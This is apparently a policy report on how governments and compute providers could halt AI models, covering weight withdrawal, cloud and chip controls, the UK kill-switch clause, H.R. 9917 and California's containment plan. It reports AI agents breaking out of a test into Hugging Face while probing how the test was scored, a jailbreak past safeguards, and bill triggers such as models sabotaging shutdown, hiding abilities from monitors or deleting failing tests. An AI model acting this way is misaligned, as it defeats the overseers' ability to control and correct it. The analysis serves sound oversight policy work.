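The 3D-printed gun is also the closest precedent for ordering a published file offline. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted plans for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days the State Department told the company to remove them while it considered whether posting them broke arms export rules, and the company complied. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times, and copies were on file-sharing sites.

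Defense Distributed sued in 2015, claiming that the files were speech protected by the First Amendment. The next year, an appeals court refused to let it resume publication during the case, but did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states then won a court order blocking it. The Liberator files remained available elsewhere throughout these disputes.

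Lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights, which mainly work as instructions for a machine, from source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a clear claim to the strongest protection. Under that standard, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule to restrict them.

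Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the file itself, because people don't read model weights to learn what their author thinks. But courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance, the only kind that can fully stop a release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. In practice, this would mean quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, which would burden the government little and make an order more likely to be upheld in court.

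### Government action in 2026

As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a government ordering a developer to withdraw released weights. The US government came closest to acting after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Officials considered an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma. They also considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to obtain American chips, but would not remove copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

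Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", arguing that these would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). By mid-October the US government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over the alleged copying of American models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

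Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the administration's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that they should not be excused from measures to reduce risk. The exemption looks backwards, because officials can ask OpenAI to restrict a hosted model at any time, but can only do this for an open-weight model before its weights are uploaded.

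China has been moving towards controlling models before they are released. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to the country's best models. Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source that month, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech.

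On 16 October China published a draft list of export controls with 23 additions in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code, restrict tools for finding software flaws, and require advance registration for some exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already available to download. Within a week, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

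According to the same account, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the draft would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through an API, website or app. The US has done almost the reverse, restricting a hosted service in June while leaving published weights alone. China's approach fits the technology better because it focuses on the release of weights, which nobody can undo. It still depends on officials recognising a dangerous model before its release.

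### Is it still worth halting a closed model?

Kimi K2.7, one of the weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests after the June order, has open weights. Anyone with a copy could have found the same flaws throughout the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline. If the danger was what Amazon's researchers had found, the order gave almost no protection against it.

A halt on a closed model may still be useful. According to Anthropic, K2.7 had matched only routine work. But open models are improving at more dangerous tasks too. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, it wrote working exploits for browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. That is enough to be useful to a criminal, though the flaws were already known.

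The case for a halt depends on how far behind the open models are. According to Sharma, the weights of Kimi K3 were released 48 days after Fable 5 launched, and independent measures placed K3 within one generation of the American frontier. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues put the best open models about 15 percent behind closed ones in performance, a gap that is hard to convert into time. The lag is generally months and may be longer for some abilities than for others.

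Suppose open models trail by six months on some kind of cyberattack, and the government halts the leading closed model a month after its launch. The halt can keep that ability from the general public for about five more months, however long the order lasts. Software companies could fix many flaws in that time if they can still use the halted model to find them. A halt that gives selected defenders access, as the government eventually did with Mythos 5, would therefore make better use of the delay than one that blocks everyone.

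Halting a closed model will not affect some attackers. Anthropic monitors accounts for misuse, while nobody monitors a downloaded model, so a careful criminal may already prefer a slightly weaker open one. Before halting a closed model, a regulator should test whether the best open models can do the same thing. The government could have run that test on K2.7 in an afternoon, and the result would have been a good reason to keep talking to Anthropic.

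### Stolen weights

Theft creates the same problem. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta had not allowed anyone to redistribute the weights, so unlike Microsoft with WizardLM-2, it could send copyright notices to websites that carried them. Some copies came down, but the file-sharing network has no central operator, and the weights stayed in circulation.

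Stolen weights are harder to deal with when the thief keeps them secret than when they are public. Fewer people can use them, but no hosting site has a copy to remove, and the authorities may not know that the stolen copy exists. A government order to take the developer's model offline would cut off every honest customer and leave the thief with a working copy. The order might even help the thief, because defenders would lose a tool that the thief still had.

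Preventing theft is more useful here than a halt, and large weight files are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. If a developer limited all traffic leaving the machines that store its weights to one megabit per second, copying out 500 gigabytes would take 46 days, instead of 67 minutes at one gigabit per second. Its security staff would then have a much better chance of noticing. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive. Either thief would still need a server to run the model, and many more chips to offer it to many users.

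## Enforcing a halt through cloud companies, data centres and chips

A stolen model needs a server to run on, and a developer that defied a halt on training would need tens of thousands of chips. A government can therefore send its order to the company that supplies the machines as well as to the developer. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues set out this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposing that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records on their largest customers, check those customers' claims about their work, and cut off any that broke the rules. In 2026, British legislators tried to write the last of these measures into law.

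### The British shutdown clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as electricity and water. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause adding "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them. Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored the clause, according to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI worked on it with Sobel, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

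The clause would have let ministers create the power through regulations, so nobody could have closed a data centre until those regulations existed. To use the power, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the bill covers.
- An AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
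- The compromise has a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The first condition rules out most preventive use. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, but this had not compromised any British system. The July attack on Hugging Face compromised the company's systems but probably fell well short of the third condition.

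After the bill reached the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a longer version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Sobel's version had placed duties only on data-centre operators, and the Lords version added companies that offer AI systems to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Both groups would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure communication channel to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Breaking these rules could lead to up to two years in prison.

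The exercises are probably the most valuable part. Poorly prepared managers on connected platforms made the Piper Alpha fire worse, and a kill switch at OpenAI reportedly failed in September. A company that had practised a shutdown would be more likely to find such faults before an emergency.

The draft made it a crime to neglect the preparations but did not expressly make it a crime to ignore the shutdown order itself, though the regulations might have done so. Officials could close premises or switch off systems if they reasonably believed that a company had broken the rules or was about to. They would then have to give written reasons and tell the company that it could apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, and could order compensation. The clause offered this route only after officials had stepped in, so a company contesting the minister's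 original order would presumably have to seek ordinary judicial review.

The minister would also have to report an order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days, and try to arrange a debate in each House. Anthropic's customers had no comparable assurance in June.

### What happened to the clause

The Commons debated Sobel's version on 16 June, four days after the order against Anthropic. Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Lords the next day without the clause. Fadilpašić reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026) that supporters of the Lords version called it a "vital safety net".

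On 11 September the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). Officials argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available abroad or someone developed the same thing there, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

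That argument is convincing for a chatbot. If a minister closed a London data centre, the cloud company could send British users' requests to Ireland or Germany. The argument is weaker for an AI agent that is attacking British systems from a British server, or one that an electricity company has connected to its own controls. Cutting those connections would help even if the model stayed available elsewhere. But a minister could order the electricity company to disconnect the agent, which is much less drastic than closing a data centre.

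The bill might provide part of this power anyway. Clause 43 lets ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. In February the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding an explicit power to make these companies remove or disable hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, set safety standards for some frontier systems and suspend any that failed them. That power would be more useful for prevention, because it would depend on what a system could do and could be used before an attack happened.

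The government instead proposed its own clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If so, the government would need cooperation from the same foreign companies it thought a shutdown power could not control.

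A month later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), still listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI law. They acknowledged that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is an important exception because its headquarters are in London, though its American parent supplies its computing power.

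Britain's dependence on foreign technology also exposes it to decisions made abroad. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported calls for British firms to reduce it. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 percent of Britain's public cloud market. She pointed to the withdrawal of Fable 5 as a warning that an American decision could cut off British users. MPs nevertheless voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on such dependence, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

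### Who would have to act

The right recipient for an order depends on who controls the machines.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the work | What that company can see | What else could go down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the site | The developer | Everything | Its other work there, if the whole site closes |
| Developer rents a whole site | The developer or the compute provider | The provider sees chips in use, power, network traffic and bills | The developer's permitted work there |
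| Developer rents part of a shared site | The developer or the compute provider | The provider sees the same, for each account | Other customers, if someone cuts the building's power |
| Cloud company runs the model for its own customers | The cloud company | Who uses the model, how much, and what they pay | Products that those customers have built on the model |
| Cloud company sells access but the developer runs the model | The developer, or the cloud company for its own customers | The cloud company sees accounts and payments | Products that those customers have built on the model |

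When the developer owns the site, the electricity supplier is the obvious outside company for a regulator to contact, but it can see only how much power the site takes from the grid. Cutting that supply might not shut the site down. xAI ran its own gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, and most large data centres have batteries and diesel generators that take over when the grid fails. Somebody on site would have to switch those off too.

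A compute provider can tell, without opening a customer's files, how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, which sets a ceiling on the computation. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. The total cannot exceed about 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. If the developer divided the same work equally between three providers, each would see only a third of it, and a regulator would have to add up the records from all three.

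The provider can also act more selectively than the electricity company. It can end particular jobs, block an account's access to chips, disconnect the account from the internet, or turn off individual racks. To stop only one model, though, it may need the developer to identify that model's jobs.

The provider should block large outgoing transfers before it warns the developer or stops the jobs. If it warns the developer first, someone could copy a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another cloud in about 19 minutes over a fast connection. A public service that the order does not cover could keep running during the block, because its answers to customers are tiny compared with a file of weights. After stopping the jobs, the provider should preserve the storage and logs for inspectors, and so that the developer can resume if it wins in court.

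Other companies also sell Anthropic's models, under different arrangements. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, Amazon controls the accounts where the models run, and the models' developers have no access to those accounts. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to halt a model, Amazon would therefore have to switch off the copy on Bedrock. Google also offers Claude through its own cloud. When Microsoft began selling Claude through its Foundry platform in November 2025, Anthropic still ran the model, while Microsoft handled access and billing. An order to Microsoft alone would have closed one sales channel and left the model running.

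### Amazon's conflicting interests

A compute provider is rarely a neutral enforcer. By the end of 2024, for example, Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, though it had not yet paid all of it. Amazon designs chips that Anthropic uses for training, rents data centres to Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models and uses them in its Alexa+ assistant. But Amazon also makes a rival family of models, Nova, and in November 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with $38 billion of computing over seven years. In June 2026, Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to the order against Anthropic.

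These interests conflict. A long halt would cost Amazon rent and could reduce the value of its investment, so it might act slowly or interpret an order narrowly. But customers who lost Claude might move to Nova or an OpenAI model on the same platform. Amazon had a lot to lose from Fable 5's closure, so it probably did not report the jailbreak simply to hurt a competitor. A government that relied on such reports would still need to check them independently.

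Google has a similar conflict. It invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, while its Gemini models compete with Claude. SpaceX, which also provides computing power to Anthropic, owns the company that makes Grok. Any of them could benefit commercially from enforcing an order against Anthropic more strictly than the government intended.

The conflict matters most when the provider has discretion. If a law told Amazon to cut off "dangerous" customers, Amazon would have to compare a company in which it owns shares with that company's competitors. An order that names the developer, the model and a deadline leaves much less to Amazon's judgement. The developer should receive a copy of the order so that it can complain if the provider goes further than the order requires. The provider needs legal protection for obeying, since its customer may otherwise sue for breach of contract.

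### When providers have cut customers off

Cloud companies have cut off large customers before, mostly under their own terms of service. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon decided that the social network Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January it announced that it would suspend Parler, and it took the site offline the following night. Parler sued, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler returned in mid-February with a different hosting company.

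Amazon stopped hosting Parler within about a day, but Parler replaced that service in just five weeks. A frontier developer would have more trouble finding 100,000 spare chips than Parler had finding ordinary web servers. However, Anthropic already has several suppliers, so it would still have others if it lost one.

Microsoft's dispute with Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, shows how little a provider may know about its customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without reading the unit's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

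According to the Guardian, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August report, seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement. That amount is more than 500 times the size of the checkpoint in the earlier example. If a provider investigates openly before it restricts transfers, a customer with somewhere else to go can move everything it needs out first.

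A global provider that fears penalties in one country may also apply an order more widely than the law requires, cutting off customers in another. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that EU sanctions did not govern its business in India, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

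These precedents show that providers can act quickly, but none involved a frontier training run. Parler and Nayara also noticed the loss of service immediately and objected in public. A developer whose secret internal work had stopped might prefer to keep quiet and move the work elsewhere.

### Knowing who rents the chips

A provider can enforce an order only against customers it can identify. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, including those of customers who buy through resellers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

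The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. The rule's identity checks were based on an executive order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. Its reports on AI training were based on a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The department could revive the identity checks without new legislation, but it would need another legal basis for the reports.

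Identity checks would add little to a halt on Anthropic or OpenAI, whose suppliers already know who they are. The checks would be more useful against a front company that rented chips for a developer under a halt. They would help much less against someone running stolen or downloaded weights, because renting a single eight-chip server looks like thousands of other small rentals, and a thief can use a false name.

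The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to advanced chips. American export controls cover an advanced chip that a company ships to China, but they do not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents the same chip over the internet. The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed the current version 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it was still not law when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June.

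The department already has a narrower tool. In May 2025 it warned that companies might need a licence to supply advanced chips if they knew a cloud provider would use them to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. Because this depends on what the supplier knows, providers have a reason to ask questions but also some reason to limit them.

The remote access bill deals with foreign users of American chips, so it would not let the government stop an American company from training a model on American servers. Congress would have to grant that power separately.

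### Building controls into the chips

Hardware controls could help when a provider is unwilling to act or the government does not know where the chips are. The simplest is a location check. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a system in which a trusted server sends a chip a question and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another device cannot easily impersonate it.

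No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a query is sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because the signal travels both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, so the limit is usually nearer 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying its secret key.

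The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Congress did not pass it that year. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed its own location software, which customers could choose to install. The software can help an honest data-centre owner find missing chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

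Location checks would help a regulator find chips that a developer had moved to avoid an order, but they cannot show whether those chips are training a forbidden model or serving a permitted one.

A stronger proposal is to make chips depend on a licence that expires. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes how a protected part of the chip could limit its use until it received a new, digitally signed licence. The government would only have to withhold the next licence to stop the chip, even if the owner ignored every message.

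At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 chips can complete a frontier-sized training run in about 29 days, so a 30-day licence could allow a whole run to finish after the order. A one-day licence would stop the run much sooner, but every data centre with these chips would need a new licence every day, and a fault in the licensing system or a cyberattack on it could shut them all down.

Nvidia opposes such controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and secret access points would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, because Chinese officials had just questioned it about possible tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. Reber's security argument is still serious, since anyone who stole the licensing key could use it too. Chips already in use would lack the new hardware, so expiring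 licences could help with a halt years from now but not with one this winter.

### Stopping new data centres

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of AI data centres across the United States until Congress enacts national safeguards. It has not become law. Legislators in New York and several other states proposed state-level pauses. Maine's legislature voted in April to pause large data centres until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

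Concerns about electricity prices, water and land drive much of the support for these bills. The bills are easy to enforce because inspectors can see a building site and local officials can refuse permits or grid connections. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022, mainly because of their energy use.

A pause on data centre construction would not halt any existing model or training run. Companies could replace old chips with faster ones in existing data centres, though the power supply would limit how much computing power they could add. Over several years, a national pause could slow the growth of computing power considerably, but it would give developers a strong reason to build abroad. A pause in one state would mostly move construction to another.

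### Large sites, shared sites and sites abroad

Enforcement through computing works best against the largest training runs. Few places can power and cool 100,000 chips, and companies that rent at that scale have contracts, invoices and named account managers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset of large AI systems, and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that the US government could reach much more of the world's AI computing than the UK government could.

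Shutting down these sites also tends to cause less collateral damage. Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own chips by October 2025. Closing one of its buildings would disrupt Anthropic's research and customers, but probably few unrelated businesses. A small copy of a model on a shared server is much harder to stop without affecting other customers.

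In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day, including those of British banks and the UK tax authority. A minister who closed a large shared data centre could cause the kind of disruption to essential services that the British clause was supposed to prevent. Any shutdown order should therefore start by suspending accounts and stopping computing jobs, and cut the building's power only as a last resort.

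Shutting down one site may leave the model running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many machines. If a developer split its chips equally between four providers and an order missed one, the developer would still have a quarter of its computing power. A training run that needed 29 days with all the chips could still finish in about 116 days, and the developer could still serve some customers. An order should therefore reach all compute providers at the same time, and the regulator needs an up-to-date list before the emergency.

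Foreign sites make such a list less useful. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. The US government could order the two American companies to stop work there, but it would need help from the United Arab Emirates if G42 kept the machines running. Britain would have even less influence, because it could not give orders to the operators' head offices.

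Some recent AI chips can keep a customer's weights and data encrypted in memory, so that even the cloud provider cannot read them. This protects the weights from theft, but it also prevents the provider from checking what the customer is running. The provider can still measure how much the chips are used and how much power they draw, and can switch them off.

The same hardware can give regulators some of that information back. A chip can produce a signed record of the software loaded on it, which an inspector could compare with a list of approved programs without seeing the customer's data. During a halt, the provider could run only jobs whose records match the list. The developer would have to agree to those checks in advance, and somebody would have to examine the approved software closely enough to be sure it could not train the forbidden model.

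## Shutdown powers proposed in Congress and California

A developer or cloud company can switch off a hosted model within hours, but an official needs legal authority to compel a shutdown. In June 2026, the Commerce Department relied on export law for that authority. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) an AI-specific shutdown power. In November, a report from California's government proposed a similar power for the state.

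### Which companies and models the federal bill covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. At the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier, that sum would rent 100,000 chips for two weeks. In that time, the chips could perform about half the computation required for a model to count as a frontier model under California's SB 53.

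Training DeepSeek's R1, including its base model, would cost about $9 million at that rate, far below the $100 million threshold. As chips improve, $100 million will buy more computation, so the models that fall below a fixed dollar threshold will become more capable each year.

A company counts if it runs such a model, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, even if another company developed the model. Amazon could qualify by selling Claude on its own platform, so DHS might be able to order Amazon and Anthropic to act at the same time.

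Read literally, the revenue test counts only what the company earned in the previous year from the model in question. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and earned nothing from it in 2025, so the bill would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. A court might avoid this result by reading the test to mean revenue from a company's models in general. DHS could also fix it, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. These updates are useful in a fast-moving field, but they also give the department a lot of say over which companies it can shut down.

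### Shutting down in stages

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down entirely. DHS would write the detailed rules through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the model's answers, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

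Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 worked much like the last of these, since an older model answered the requests that the new classifier blocked. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a fallback before June, they might have avoided closing the whole service.

Unlike the failed British clause, the bill does not expressly require companies to practise a shutdown, though DHS could add that requirement to its rules. The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose kill switch failed in an emergency, as OpenAI's reportedly did in September, might therefore face no penalty if it repaired the switch within that period.

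### What would trigger an order

DHS could give an order only after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, and none of them counts if it happens during structured testing:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
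- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these requires no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program appear to work is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The company would have 15 days to report each such incident, and a popular model might cause thousands a week. Any order must be proportionate to the incident, so a deleted test should not lead to a shutdown, but it would still meet the legal condition for DHS to issue some kind of order.

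DHS could also use this power only after a listed incident had happened. If a test showed that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, DHS could not use this power to keep the model off the market.

The sponsors present the bill as an answer to both of the summer's emergencies. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But H.R. 9917 would probably not have authorised the June order, so the government would still have needed export law. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, and nobody reported any harm from it.

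### Duties, penalties and review

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would have to verify compliance through audits, inspections or other forensic work. Preserving the weights protects the evidence and lets the company resume service quickly if the order was a mistake. But the company would still have a working model, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody inside was running it.

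Disobeying an emergency order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the higher fine would be about 15 percent of daily revenue. Such a company might decide that a few days of defiance were worth the fine. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene, and defying a judge would be much riskier for the company than paying a fine.

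The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill gives customers no similar way to challenge an order. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, a problem Anthropic faced in June.

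### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so its drafters almost certainly did not have the attack in mind. This may explain why the text applies so poorly to the attack.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles to applying the bill to the attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began inside a test. The bill also covers systems that a company offers to others, but OpenAI had not released the model involved.

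The testing exclusion is open to argument. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents had reached the internet. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and the agents were still trying to learn how the test was scored. DHS could reply that Hugging Face's servers were never part of a test, so the attack on them happened outside it. A court might well agree, because otherwise a company could avoid the law by calling any risky work a test. Still, DHS would have been relying on a disputed reading during an emergency.

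The second obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.6, which selected companies were already using, also took part in the attack. However, OpenAI had earned nothing from GPT-5.6 in 2025. The $100 million cost test does not mention release, and the bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". If OpenAI qualified through the models it already sold, that phrase could also include the unreleased model, provided it had cost enough to develop.

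Even on the reading most favourable to DHS, the power would have come too late to prevent the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 19–20 July, a week after it ended, and the bill would have given the company until early August to report it. An audit could still have been useful, because OpenAI did not find the last checkpoint from the research model's family until 29 July.

Congress could fix the exclusion with one sentence that ends it as soon as a system acts without permission on a computer outside the test environment. Developers could still run dangerous tests in isolation without each one counting as a reportable incident.

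### The bill's prospects

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. In August he argued that the matter was urgent because advanced closed models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He will have more influence in the new Congress because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, elected him their caucus chair on 18 November.

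A rival proposal would let an official act before anyone was hurt. On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the trade blog Bureau of AI. The outline includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but the official would have much less guidance than H.R. 9917 gives in deciding what counts as serious and immediate.

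### California's emergency order and containment plan

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024 and returned to the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In his order, he asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency worked with four outside experts and published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

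The report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, with court review afterwards. This power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article. The company would therefore get the first chance to act, which is sensible when it knows its own systems best. However, the power would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI was slow to notice the attack but did not refuse to stop the test.

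Each developer would also have to prepare a containment plan, with separate controls on computing power, AI agents, employees' access and public deployment. These would let officials stop the dangerous activity and leave the rest alone. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, they could require the company to cut its agents off from the internet and suspend access to the research model, while customers continued to use ChatGPT. If a public model was the problem, the company could shut off public access while a small team worked on repairs.

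The report also covers what internet and power companies could do. An internet provider could disconnect a data centre, which would end its public service and keep agents from reaching other networks, but training could continue inside. Cutting the power would stop training too, unless the site had its own generators. Both steps would be most useful as a backup if neither the developer nor the compute provider would act.

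### Who would check the plan

The report calls for independent testing of developers' controls throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It builds on SB 813, a state law on independent verification organisations that took its final form in September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and on a second law that creates a register of AI auditors.

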